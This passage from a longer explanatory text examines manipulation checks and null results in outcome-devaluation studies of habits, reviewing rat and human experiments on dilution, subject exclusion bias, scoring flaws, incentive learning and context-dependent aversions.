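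Dilution also weakens equivalence tests. Suppose the confidence interval shows that the average difference is no more than 2 presses per minute. If the devaluation worked in only 40% of the rats, the difference in those rats could still be as large as 2 / 0.4 = 5 presses per minute. As that share approaches zero, the data stop placing any limit on how goal-directed the rats might be.

A partly failed devaluation can also look like a partly formed habit. An average drop of 5 presses would result if half the rats were goal-directed and the devaluation worked in all of them, or if all the rats were goal-directed and the devaluation worked in half. So when rats with long training show half the effect of rats with brief training, the researcher needs to know whether the aversion took hold equally often in both groups.

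Dividing 4 by 0.4 undoes the dilution and recovers the effect of 10, but only if the procedure does not affect behaviour where the devaluation fails. That assumption would be false if, for instance, an injection made a rat press less for a day without giving it any aversion to the food. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, caution that the data cannot directly confirm this kind of assumption.

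### Why not drop the subjects that fail?

The obvious alternative is to analyse only the agents that pass the check. Aronow and colleagues found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped subjects based on a check made after the treatment. Ejelöv and Luke (2020), quoted in *Secondary benefits of manipulation checks*, surveyed manipulation checks in social psychology and concluded that researchers rarely used them in analysis except to exclude data. According to *To be or not to be in the sample?*, some authors recommend excluding subjects who fail the check because it increases statistical power, while others warn that it endangers randomization.

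The warning is justified. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but removing selected members of one group may make them differ.

Dropping rats that fail the check can make the rest look goal-directed even if they all press purely out of habit. For example, half the rats in both the devalued and control groups might have large appetites and press 20 times a minute, while the other half have small appetites and press 10 times, so each group averages 15. After the devaluation, the devalued rats with large appetites still eat the food, so the experimenter drops them for failing the check. The remaining devalued rats average 10 presses against 15 for the controls, which makes them look goal-directed although the devaluation did not change any rat's pressing.

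Dropping subjects can create a false null result just as easily. Suppose all the rats are goal-directed, but those with small appetites ate too little before the injection to form an aversion. They fail the check, and the experimenter drops them. The remaining rats, which have large appetites, have cut their pressing from 20 to 15, but 15 is also the average of the complete control group, so comparing the two groups hides a real effect.

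Dropping subjects who fail the check can bias the comparison even when the failure rates in the two groups are equal. Aronow and colleagues prove this with an imaginary population and two treatments, neither of which affects anyone's response. A third of the people have a response of 1 and pass the check only under treatment B. Another third have a response of 0 and pass only under treatment A. The rest have a response of 0 and pass under both. Two thirds pass under each treatment, but the average response among those who pass is 0 under A and 0.5 under B.

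Their own data show how this can happen. They repeated a survey experiment in which Americans read about a possible strike on a terrorist laboratory and said whether they would approve of using nuclear weapons. The share of participants who failed the check differed negligibly between two versions of the story (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one version and 63.7% in the other.

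Aronow and colleagues do not object to dropping participants who fail a check given before the treatment. A researcher can therefore require participants to show, before the devaluation, that they know which action earns which outcome. This reasoning does not extend to dropping participants based on a consumption test, because that test is meant to detect a change caused by the treatment.

For checks after the treatment, they recommend keeping everyone and reporting the full comparison. That avoids the bias but leaves the dilution, which is a serious problem when the result is null. The better remedy is a devaluation that works in nearly every agent, and a pilot study can help researchers find one.

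Another solution in experiments on programs is to copy each program, devalue the outcome for one copy, and drop both copies if the devaluation fails. The two groups then still contain the same programs, but the result applies only to programs in which the devaluation works.

### The dispute over checks in psychology

Some psychologists think manipulation checks do more harm than good. *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) argues that a passed check cannot confirm the explanation of a positive result, because the manipulation may have changed several things at once. *Making inferential leaps* calls checks "at best uninformative".

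Yet Fayant and colleagues report a partial exception from a 1998 paper by Sigall and Mills. When the expected effect does not appear, a passed check may rule out a failed manipulation. They consider this benefit relatively small in general, since the check might be detecting something that merely accompanies the intended change. But the exception applies directly to insensitivity, where the expected effect is absent. In the calculation above, passing a check with a 10% rate of false passes raised the probability from 0.56 to 0.82, a large benefit. Their objection is therefore a reason to find out how often a check passes when it shouldn't.

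A check can also change the result of the experiment. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, describe an experiment in which sadness lowered people's ratings of their lives, but not if the researchers had first asked about their feelings. Giving rats a consumption test before the devaluation test could change how they behave, since tasting sucrose again after illness did so in the second experiment by Balleine and colleagues.

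Running the check afterwards avoids this, but the devaluation may have worn off by then. Hauser and colleagues suggest using unobtrusive measures or running the experiment both with and without the check, but they prefer testing the manipulation on a separate group beforehand. However, even if the procedure works in a pilot study or a positive control, it may have failed in the agents that kept responding.

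Many existing checks are poor. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed 143 experiments from the 2018 issues of a leading social psychology journal. Half included some kind of check, but the reviewers considered the check genuine in only nine experiments. Many of the other checks only tested whether participants remembered the instructions, or made the desired answer obvious.

In the meta-analysis on moral dilemmas, 58 effect sizes came from studies with at least one manipulation check, and the checks were passed for 56 of them. The manipulations may nearly always have worked, but it may also be that the checks were easy to pass or that studies with failed checks tend not to be published. Average effects did not differ significantly between studies with passed checks and the others, so there is little sign that passing a check indicated a stronger manipulation.

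### Positive evidence for a habit

Even with a good check, insensitivity could be due to confusion, apathy or exploration. Turner and Balleine therefore propose that researchers also look for positive evidence that a particular stimulus triggers a particular action.

They trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals, one a noise with a steady light and the other clicks with a flashing light. During each signal, only one lever earned sucrose pellets. Both levers earned the same pellets, so a general desire for pellets gave a rat no reason to prefer either lever, and it had to use the signal to press the right one.

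After half the rats had acquired an aversion to the pellets, both groups still chose mainly the correct lever in extinction, and the averse rats pressed about as much as the controls. Confused or apathetic rats would be unlikely to choose so accurately, so the result counts against confusion and apathy, which insensitivity alone does not rule out.

Accurate choice does not establish a habit either. In a second experiment, Turner and Balleine made one signal less reliable late in training, so that rats could earn pellets during only half its presentations. The rats still favoured the correct lever during that signal, but now the devalued rats pressed it less than the controls did. They evidently knew that the signal meant this lever would earn pellets, and took the pellets' value into account. During the reliable signal, the same rats remained insensitive to devaluation. Turner and Balleine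 therefore call a response a habit only if a specific stimulus controls it and it is insensitive to devaluation.

The insensitivity half of this criterion still rests on a null result, which in the first experiment came from two groups of ten rats. It still needs a manipulation check, because a goal-directed rat that wanted the pellets as much as before would choose the correct lever and press it at the normal rate. Turner and Balleine's combined check ruled out this explanation, since the devalued rats earned and ate fewer pellets than the controls.

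## What happens when the check is made only on the group average?

A manipulation check on the group average can show that a devaluation worked overall even if it failed in the participants who kept responding. This possibility is central to a long-running dispute about human habits, which began when Tricomi and colleagues (2009) seemed to find that long training makes people's actions insensitive to devaluation, as Adams had found in rats.

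### An effect of training that others could not reproduce

Tricomi's participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at abstract images. One image signalled that pressing a certain key could earn a sweet snack, and another that a different key could earn a savoury one. Participants pressed as often as they liked, and a snack became available every ten seconds on average. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three days. Each then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. In extinction, the one-day group pressed less for that snack than for the other, while the three-day group kept pressing for both.

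*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to make people's actions habitual through long training. Two repeated Tricomi's task, and in two others people learned to avoid electric shocks or loud noises. If Tricomi's effect was as large as it looked, 16 people in total would have been enough for an 80% chance of finding it again. De Wit and colleagues tested at least 24 people in each group, because small studies can exaggerate the size of an effect.

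Four laboratories then repeated the task together. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) analysed 306 people in five samples. In every sample, pressing fell more for the devalued snack than for the other one. The amount of training made no significant difference to this effect in any sample.

None of these replications had taken place in a working scanner, where noise, stress or the strange surroundings might encourage habits. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, therefore ran the experiment with 123 people in a scanner. The one-day group had two eight-minute training sessions and the three-day group had twelve. Again, longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation.

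On these averages, people looked goal-directed however long they had trained, but the individual results looked quite different. Pool and colleagues scored each person on how much more their pressing had fallen for the devalued snack than for the other. A statistical clustering model sorted 94 people into a group that had clearly adapted and 212 into a group that had adapted little or not at all. The second group included 68% of those who had trained for one day and 71% of those who had trained for three days. Gera and colleagues found that a similar majority had adapted little or not at all.

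### Habits within a day, or snacks that people still wanted?

Pool and colleagues suggest that most of these people had formed a habit on the first day. If so, two more days of training could change little, which would explain why the groups did not differ. The task also makes rewards available at variable intervals, which favours habits in rats. The researchers also had reason to think the devaluation had worked, because hunger fell in every sample and people's liking fell more for the snack they had eaten than for the other.

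An exploratory analysis of 199 participants who had completed questionnaires seemed to fit this account. Among people with little anxiety and worry, longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. More anxious people were insensitive even after one day of training. Since anxious people tend to avoid scanner studies, Pool and colleagues suggest that Tricomi's volunteers may have been unusually calm, which would explain the original result. But Gera's study also recruited people for scanning and found no effect of training. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, using the same questionnaires, found no influence of stress.

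Vázquez-Millán and colleagues favour another explanation, that many participants still wanted the supposedly devalued snack. They doubt that a habit could reach full strength in a day, since habits are supposed to grow with repetition. They also point out that participants are under no time pressure in the test, so those who found the snack unpleasant should have had time to stop themselves, even if they had formed a habit.

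Participants may also have kept pressing for ordinary reasons. Besides wanting to save the snack for later, they may have thought the experimenter wanted them to collect as much as possible, or they may have been bored. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they felt embarrassed or wanted to finish the experiment. Gera and colleagues tried to prevent this by serving the snack in a bowl of about 1.4 litres, offering refills and asking people whether they were sure they had had enough. Pool and colleagues concede that nobody had to eat what they earned and that pressing a key took almost no effort.

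An experiment that Eder and Dignath review suggests that devaluing a reward has a less lasting effect when people do not have to consume it straight away. Participants learned to press keys for two lemonades, and also learned which symbols went with which drink. The researchers then made one lemonade taste bad. If participants had to drink their earnings after each part of the test, the symbol for the bad lemonade no longer made them press more for it. If they could take the drinks away in bottles, the symbol lost its influence at first but regained it in the second part. The experiment measured the symbols' influence on key pressing, which can differ from sensitivity to devaluation in an ordinary test.

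### How many people can a successful check leave out?

The liking ratings in Pool's study passed the check easily, with p < 0.001 in every sample. This rules out the possibility that devaluation failed in everyone, but it does not show how many people it failed in.

The published effect sizes give a limit. Pool and colleagues report partial eta squared, a measure of the strength of an effect that runs from 0 to 1. For a simple comparison of ratings before and after eating, it amounts to:

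partial eta squared = (average shift)² / average of the squared shifts

Suppose a share p of the participants shift their preference away from the eaten snack by an amount d, and the others do not shift. The average shift is pd and the average squared shift is pd², so partial eta squared is p²d² / pd² = p. If the people who shift do so by different amounts, it is smaller than p. Partial eta squared is therefore the smallest share of participants who could have shifted.

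In Pool's five samples, the minimum share of participants whose liking for the eaten snack fell, relative to the other snack, ranged from 43% to 74%. These limits are approximate because the analysis also took account of the training groups. In the sample with the lowest value, up to 57% of participants might have liked the eaten snack as much as before, relative to the other snack. This is a worst case, not an estimate, but the group check cannot exclude it.

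The same limit also weakens the claim that the devaluation failed. Averaged over the five samples, more than half of people must have shifted, but only 31% were in the cluster that clearly adapted its pressing. So a complete failure of the devaluation can't explain everyone who kept pressing. Some people must have liked the snack less and pressed for it anyway, because they still liked it enough, had another reason to earn it or had formed a habit.

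The group check was adequate for a claim about the average participant. But Pool and colleagues also classified individuals, and claiming that a particular person has a habit requires evidence that the outcome had lost its value for that person. The same problem arises when an experimenter trains a batch of artificial agents from different random starting points. A large average fall in the value of a chest could come from only half the batch, while the other half collects keys because it still values chests.

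### Turning the reward into a loss

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues repeated the experiment with a devaluation that they expected to work in nearly everyone. Instead of snacks, participants earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which added equally to a payment of up to €15. After training, participants read a message that, because of a crisis, obtaining one of the two, for example gold, would now reduce their money. They had no reason to save the devalued outcome for later, and they did not have to eat anything.

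The researchers tested 123 students and excluded 16 who had not learned which image went with which reward. They checked this before the devaluation, so the exclusions could not depend on how the devaluation affected people. Of the 107 who remained, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three.

After the announcement, participants rated both rewards from −5 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant). The reported statistics imply that the devalued reward scored about 9 points below the other in the one-day group and about 8 points below in the three-day group, where the largest possible gap was 10. The researchers did not collect ratings before the announcement, so they could not measure each person's change. But the two rewards had been worth the same amount of money, so the announcement is the obvious cause of the gap.

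Pressing for the devalued reward fell sharply in both groups, and longer training again made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted a single cluster of goal-directed people, but they found two, a sensitive cluster of 71 people and an insensitive one of 36. The insensitive share was 34%, about half of the 69% in Pool's study.

Even among the 36, most had reduced their pressing for the devalued reward more than for the other, so the group was not insensitive in the usual sense. Its average score was similar to that of the *sensitive* clusters in the earlier studies. The sorting method can find groups that differ from each other even if everyone has responded to the devaluation to some degree. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore think "high" and "low" sensitivity would be better labels.

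This is probably their strongest evidence. The training closely followed the earlier studies. If it creates habits in most people within a day, those habits should already have existed when the message appeared, but most people stopped or cut back.

### Why liking predicted behaviour and hunger did not

The researchers then asked whether the people who kept pressing were those who still liked the devalued reward. In their own data they compared each person's ratings of the two rewards. For the Pool and Gera data they calculated how much more liking had fallen for the eaten snack than for the other, and separately how much hunger had fallen. They correlated these measures with the change in pressing, using ranks, so that a correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly:

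| Data | Devaluation | Correlation of behavioural change with liking | Correlation of behavioural change with hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | Money became a loss | 0.32 | Not applicable |
| Pool and colleagues | Satiety | 0.20 | 0.05, not significant |
| Gera and colleagues | Satiety | 0.275 | −0.16, not significant |

In all three data sets, the people whose liking ratings showed devaluation most clearly tended to change their behaviour most. They gave these ratings before the test, so they could not have adjusted them to justify how they had pressed.

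Hunger fell a great deal, both in people who adapted and in people who did not, but the size of the fall did not predict who would adapt. The reason is easy to see in three invented participants, who all become equally full after eating crisps:

| Participant | Hunger (1 to 10) | Liking for crisps | Liking for chocolate | Fall in liking for crisps beyond that for chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
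| Tired of crisps | 8 → 2 | 4 → −3 | 4 → 3 | 6 |
| Tired of all food | 8 → 2 | 4 → −1 | 4 → −1 | 0 |
| Full but still fond of crisps | 8 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 1 |

All three participants pass a check based on hunger ratings. But the devaluation test compares pressing for crisps with pressing for chocolate, and only the first participant has much reason to treat them differently. The second may press equally rarely for both snacks, and the third equally often, even if they are entirely goal-directed.

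A check should therefore measure the same contrast as the test, which here is how much more value the devalued snack has lost than the other snack. A rating of the devalued snack alone would have caught the third participant but missed the second. The second participant's pattern may have occurred in the real studies, since liking for both snacks fell significantly in the Pool and Gera data. In Pool's data, people who did not adapt also liked the other snack somewhat less after the meal than people who adapted, although this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

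### What the correlations leave open

These correlations are modest and come from unplanned analyses. Squaring them shows that liking accounts for about 10% of the variation in people's rank order for behavioural change in the new study, 8% in Gera's and 4% in Pool's. The true relationship may well be stronger, because both measures are noisy. Each liking score rests on a few single ratings, and the test allowed only three short periods of pressing for each outcome. If half the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.64 would appear as 0.32.

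More seriously, such a correlation could arise even if most of the people who kept pressing had habits. Suppose that 70 of 100 invented participants are habitual and 30 are goal-directed, and that the devaluation works for half of each group. The habitual participants all keep pressing, and the goal-directed ones stop only if the devaluation worked. Fifteen people therefore stop, all of them among the 50 for whom it worked, and 70 of the 85 who keep pressing are habitual. The correlation between successful devaluation and stopping is still 0.42, higher than any of the three in the real data.

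The correlation shows only that *some* people acted on what the outcome was worth to them. To find out about the others, a researcher has to look at the people in whom the devaluation clearly worked and count how many kept pressing. In the invented sample, 35 of those 50 people kept pressing. If all 100 people in the sample had been goal-directed, none of the 50 would have.

Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) come close to this count in a later experiment, reported in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*. They excluded everyone who did not clearly avoid a devalued coin when they could choose coins freely, and still classed 53 of the 108 people in their main sample as habitual. Failed devaluation is a less convincing explanation for these 53 people, so it probably does not explain every case of insensitivity in humans.

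Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also compared the clusters directly and found that people who adapted less rated the devalued reward higher than people who adapted more. But they still rated it well below the other reward, so as a group they had noticed the announcement. The comparison also looks less precise than reported. Part of the analysis has 1,821 degrees of freedom, which should reflect the number of independent observations, but the 107 people gave only two ratings each, one per reward. The correlations are safer evidence because they use one pair of values per person.

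The comparison with the earlier studies is also limited, because we can't tell how much of the fall from 69% to 34% was due to the better devaluation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a group that ate snacks to satiety. Their experiment differed from Pool's in the kind of reward as well as in how it was devalued, and their participants were all students at one university.

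An explicit announcement could also encourage people to think about what they are doing. A participant might have a strong habit of pressing for gold but suppress it after reading that gold now costs money. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that other researchers have found habits after announcing such changes. But those experiments required people to respond quickly, so they do not show that people would still act on habit after an announcement when they can take their time.

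The time people take to respond seems to matter. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched between two sets of learned responses. Long practice biased them towards the more familiar set when they responded after about half a second to a second, but the bias had mostly disappeared by about three seconds. Participants in the snack and money experiments may therefore have formed habits and then overridden them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether this happened. Their results give good reason to doubt that most of Pool's participants were pressing out of habit, but they don't rule out that habits had formed.

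The repeated failures to find an effect of training also don't show that training has no effect on human habits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports a similar failure with a test that changes whether an action affects the outcome. It attributes the failure mainly to an insensitive test, though it says three days of training may have been too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* attributes such failures more to laboratory training, which packs practice into a few long sessions in an unfamiliar place, whereas everyday habits develop over weeks or months in familiar surroundings.

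### People who stopped pressing and still counted as insensitive

When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues looked again at their own data, they found people in the insensitive cluster who had *never* pressed for the devalued reward during the test. The devaluation had plainly affected these people's behaviour, or at least nothing suggested that they were still working for the reward. The fault lay in the score, which they had taken over from Pool and colleagues:

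score = (change in pressing for the valued outcome) − (change in pressing for the devalued outcome)

Each change is the rate of pressing in the test minus the rate at the end of training. If pressing for the valued outcome stays the same, the score is simply the number of presses per second that the person has given up for the devalued one. Someone who pressed slowly to begin with has few to give up:

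| Invented participant | Presses per second for each outcome in training | Presses for valued outcome in test | Presses for devalued outcome in test | Score | Share of test presses for valued outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, stops completely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 100% |
| Fast, mostly carries on | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 57% |

The score makes the fast participant look more than three times as sensitive, even though they still press three times a second for a worthless outcome. The slow participant could not have scored higher than 0.3 without pressing more for the valued outcome. A cluster analysis based on such scores may partly sort people by how fast they press.

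This may also have distorted a comparison between the training groups. In the money experiment, 40 of the 52 people with three days of training were in the sensitive cluster, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues take this as a sign that longer training made people more goal-directed, perhaps because they understood the task better. But the three-day group also pressed faster before the devaluation, so their pressing rate could drop by more. They could therefore have scored higher even if people in both groups stopped pressing for the devalued reward equally often.

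Pool and Gera used the same kind of score, so their insensitive clusters may also include slow pressers who stopped. A better individual check on the devaluation would not correct this, because the error is in how the researchers measured the response. Johri and colleagues scored their test as a share, as in the last column of the table, which removes the dependence on overall speed. One or two presses can change a share greatly when someone hardly presses at all, so Johri and colleagues also excluded people who had responded less than once every two seconds during training.

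## Can the check be passed and the null result still mislead?

Yes, because a check shows only that devaluation changed the response it measured, in the place where it was run. A rat that refuses sucrose from a dish dislikes sucrose at that moment, while tasting it. It may not have known this a day earlier, when it was in a chamber with a lever and no sucrose. In several experiments, rats kept working for a food they would have refused, for reasons other than habit.

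### Rats that had to taste the sucrose again

According to Balleine and colleagues, Balleine and Dickinson in 1991 compared two accounts of how illness lowers the value of a food. In the first, sucrose becomes a signal of illness, so a single pairing with illness should make a rat stop working for it. In the second, the pairing forms only a hidden connection between sucrose and illness. The rat keeps working for sucrose as if its value were unchanged until it next tastes some and discovers that it has become unpleasant. The researchers call this discovery incentive learning.

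To decide between the accounts, researchers trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride either immediately or after a delay. Some of the rats then tasted sucrose again before an extinction test. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats that had tasted it again.

A consumption test given after the devaluation test would not reveal this problem. A rat that had not tasted sucrose since its illness would try some, find it unpleasant and leave the rest, so it would pass the check. This would correctly show that the pairing had made sucrose unpleasant, but the rat would have found this out only from its first mouthful during the check, too late to affect the devaluation test. A reacquisition test has the same weakness, because the rat would find out from the first sucrose it earned.

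Many experiments avoid the problem because they pair the food with illness several times, so the rat tastes the food again at the second pairing. Steinfeld's rats had six injections, so they had plenty of opportunity to find out. The risk is greater after a single pairing, or when researchers change how hungry or thirsty an animal is without letting it try the food in its new state.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, showed the same gap by making an outcome more valuable. They trained rats that had free access to water to press a lever for a flavoured, sugary or starchy drink. On other days, some of the rats tried the drink while thirsty, and the rest tried it only when they were not. The researchers then withheld water from half of each set, which gave four groups of seven rats.

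In extinction, the thirsty rats that had tried the drink while thirsty pressed more than the other three groups. Thirsty rats without that experience pressed no more than rats that had all the water they wanted. But once pressing delivered the drink again, both thirsty groups pressed more than the others, with no reliable difference between them. The drink was evidently worth about the same to both thirsty groups, but only the rats that had tried it while thirsty acted on that value in extinction.

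A general change in mood or energy does not explain incentive learning well. Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe an earlier experiment in which thirsty rats learned two actions, each for a different drink. The rats had tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. In a test without thirst, the rats cut back mainly on the action for the drink they had tried while not thirsty.

### Why Rescorla's rats did not need another taste

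Robert Rescorla obtained contrary results in 1992 and 1994. His hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sucrose solution. He then paired one food with illness once and did not let the rats taste it again. In extinction, they still cut back on the action that had earned that food.

Balleine and colleagues suggest that the equipment explains the difference. In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the sucrose. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last action before the food. In the experiments with a panel, illness reduced panel pushing whether or not the rats had tasted the sucrose again. A 1995 study had found that lever pressing responded directly to changes in hunger once the experimenters removed the panel. Perhaps devaluation immediately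 affects the last action before the food, while earlier actions change only after the animal has tasted the food again.

The experiments with two actions in sequence tested this idea for aversions caused by illness. Balleine and colleagues fixed the panels open and trained 16 rats to perform two actions for water. Half pulled the chain first, and half pressed the lever first. The rats then worked for sucrose in one 30-minute session. They had learned the order, since they were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first. Performing the second action did not make the first more likely. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after this session, and the eight control rats received it six hours later.

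In the second experiment, all 16 new rats received the injection immediately. The next day, the researchers removed the lever and chain from the chambers and gave eight rats 30 small portions of sucrose. The other eight received water. The extinction test followed a day later:

| Experiment | Groups compared | First action in extinction | Second action in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate or delayed injection | No reliable difference (F < 1) | Lower after immediate injection (F = 11.9) |
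| 2 | Sucrose or water after the injection | Lower after sucrose (F = 7.0) | No reliable difference (F < 1) |

An F value measures the difference between groups relative to the variation among rats within each group. For these comparisons, a value above about 4.6 is significant at the 5% level. A significant effect on one action and a non-significant effect on the other would not prove that the actions differed, so the researchers also tested that difference directly. The difference was significant in both experiments (F = 5.5 and F = 10.1).

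In the first experiment, both actions became less frequent once they earned sucrose again (F = 13.2). The same happened in the second experiment, to a similar degree in both groups, so the extra taste of sucrose had not simply given one group a stronger aversion.

The second experiment also counts against the idea that the first action was a habit. The chamber had no lever or chain when the rats tasted the sucrose again, so they could not have learned from this that either action was now unrewarding. In the Q-learning example, such an experience would not change the stored value of the earlier action. The rats seem to have known that the first action led to sucrose, but to have acted on an outdated value for the sucrose. The groups were small and averaged fewer than 3.5 responses a minute, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

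Balleine and colleagues suggest why devaluation affects the earlier action only after the rat tastes the sucrose again. The last action may be connected mainly with the most noticeable features of sucrose, which illness devalues first. The earlier action may be connected with less noticeable features, which become unpleasant only when the rat encounters them together with the more noticeable ones.

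The alternative is that two processes control the actions. The sight of the last lever or chain may excite the rat because it signals sucrose, and illness could remove that excitement even if the rat doesn't taste sucrose again. The earlier action would depend on the value the rat has learned by consuming the sucrose. In support of this explanation, Corbit and Balleine found in 2003 that a separately trained signal for food increased the last action in a sequence but not the first.

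If the second explanation is right, a positive result can also mislead. A rat might press less after devaluation because the lever no longer excites it, without considering what pressing earns. In the invented mazes, the program picks up keys before it opens chests. After devaluation it may stop opening chests but still collect keys, and the experimenter could not tell why it stopped from the refusal alone.

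### An aversion that stays in another room

A rat that has tasted the devalued food again may still not apply what it learned when it is tested in a different place. In *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, Parkes and colleagues (2016) trained rats to perform two actions for two foods. They then gave the rats one of the foods for an hour in separate feeding cages and tested them immediately, two hours later or five hours later.

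At the two shorter delays, the rats ate less of that food and performed its action less than the other. After five hours they still ate less of it, so they would have passed a consumption test, but they no longer favoured the action for the other food, which looks like a habit. Yet when the hour of feeding took place in the chamber where the rats had learned the actions, they were still sensitive to devaluation five hours later, so the original training alone can't explain the insensitivity. Parkes and colleagues suggest that the rats may have needed cues from their surroundings for the food's value to guide their actions.

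The same problem complicates research on sign-tracking, which means approaching a signal for food instead of the place where the food will arrive. In one setup, a lever slides into a chamber just before pellets drop into a recess. Unlike in ordinary lever pressing, the rat doesn't have to press to get the pellets, but some rats press, lick and bite the lever anyway. Others go to the recess, which is called goal-tracking. Sign-tracking can persist even when it makes an animal lose food, so some researchers think it resembles a habit. Although the rat doesn't need to sign-track to get the food, researchers can still ask whether the behavior depends on the food's value.

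Several experiments suggested that sign-tracking is not sensitive to outcome devaluation. Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, suspected that in some of these experiments the rats' aversion to the food had not transferred to the test chamber. They gave 20 rats twelve daily sessions with two levers. In each session, one lever appeared 25 times for ten seconds, each time followed by two food pellets, and the other appeared equally often without food.

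Ten rats then ate pellets and received lithium chloride in that same chamber, with the levers withdrawn. The other ten did so in plastic tubs elsewhere. By the end of the pairings, both groups were refusing nearly all the pellets in the place where they had become ill. The researchers then tested both groups in the lever chamber, first in extinction and the next day with pellets:

| Measurement | Became ill in the lever chamber | Became ill elsewhere |
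|---|---|---|
| Pairings of food and illness | 6–7 | 3 |
| Pellets eaten at the end of the pairings | Almost none | Almost none |
| Lever pressing in extinction | Reduced | Little changed |
| Lever pressing when pellets followed again | Reduced | Little changed |
| Pellets eaten in the lever chamber | Few | Well over half |

In extinction, pressing fell by an estimated 16 presses per minute more in the rats that had become ill in the lever chamber than in those that had become ill elsewhere (95% confidence interval 3 to 28). Both groups would have passed a consumption test in the place where they became ill. In the second group, the aversion had largely failed to carry over to the lever chamber, which could be seen only from the number of pellets they ate there.

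The groups also differed in other ways. The rats that became ill in the lever chamber needed about twice as many pairings, perhaps because they had often eaten there safely. Amaya and colleagues acknowledge that the extra pairings may have made the aversion last longer. Eight of the ten rats in the other group had undergone brain surgery as controls for a separate study, as had four in the lever-chamber group. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of place, but it does show that a check in the wrong place can mislead.

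Three further experiments, with 16 rats each, support the importance of place. Rats that had begun to refuse pellets in transport boxes ate more of them when the researchers moved the pairings to the lever chamber. After further pairings there, they refused the pellets and pressed the lever less than control rats. To test whether fear of the chamber explained the reduced pressing, one experiment used control rats that became ill in the same places without eating pellets. The rats with an aversion to pellets pressed less than these controls once pressing produced pellets again (p = 0.001). The evidence from extinction was weaker (p = 0.040), and Amaya and colleagues describe it as only a trend.

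These results cast doubt on earlier reports of insensitivity. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, found that sign-tracking increased after they paired sucrose with illness. According to Amaya and colleagues, those rats had only one pairing, and both the pairing and the later consumption test took place in their home cages. In an earlier study from Amaya's laboratory, rats became ill in transport boxes after three to five meals of pellets. One group then ate about 45 of 50 pellets in the lever chamber.

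Amaya and colleagues raise a similar concern about an experiment by Vandaele and colleagues in which rats kept pressing despite an aversion to the food. Those rats had become ill in their home cages and still ate about half of the devalued food in the test chamber. A reliable difference in consumption between them and control rats does not mean that the food had lost all its value, and the remaining value may have supported some of the pressing.

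A later study, *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects*, used four to five pairings in the test chamber and found a large fall in both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. But it points out that sign-tracking may still be harder to change. In Morrison's experiment, the goal-tracking rats visited the food recess less after the same brief devaluation in the home cage, so at least some of the aversion must have carried over to the test chamber.

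*Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (Nasser, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives further evidence that rats differ. Nasser and colleagues devalued a food that followed a light, and only later identified which rats were sign-trackers. The sign-trackers had learned the aversion as well as the other rats had, but they did not reduce their visits to the food recess when the light came on. Nasser and colleagues think that sign-trackers have trouble using a food's current value when they respond to a signal. Amaya and colleagues suspect that stronger devaluation in the test chamber would have changed these rats' behaviour too. A check in the feeding place cannot settle this disagreement, since both sides accept that the rats had learned to avoid the food there.

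In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, Kendig, Cheung and colleagues (2016) fed rats junk food in one place and ordinary chow in another, then taught them two actions for two new foods in a third. After the rats ate one of the new foods to satiety, they were insensitive to devaluation only in the place where they had eaten junk food. A check there showed that the satiety was still effective, so the devaluation is unlikely to have failed. But the rats were sensitive elsewhere, which shows that the insensitivity depended on the surroundings.

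### A meal that can interrupt a habit

The devaluation procedure can also make an action goal-directed again after it has become a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews a 2020 experiment by Bouton and his colleagues. They trained rats to press a lever for pellets until it became a habit, then paired the pellets with illness for some of them. In extinction, the rats with an aversion pressed as much as those without one.

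Other rats had the same training and pairings, but just before the test the researchers unexpectedly gave them a different kind of pellet in their home cages for 30 minutes. Among these rats, those with an aversion to the original pellets pressed less than those without. Both groups had the extra meal, so fullness alone does not explain the difference. The meal did not create the aversion either, because the rats had already acquired it. The meal seems to have changed whether the value of the original pellets controlled their pressing.

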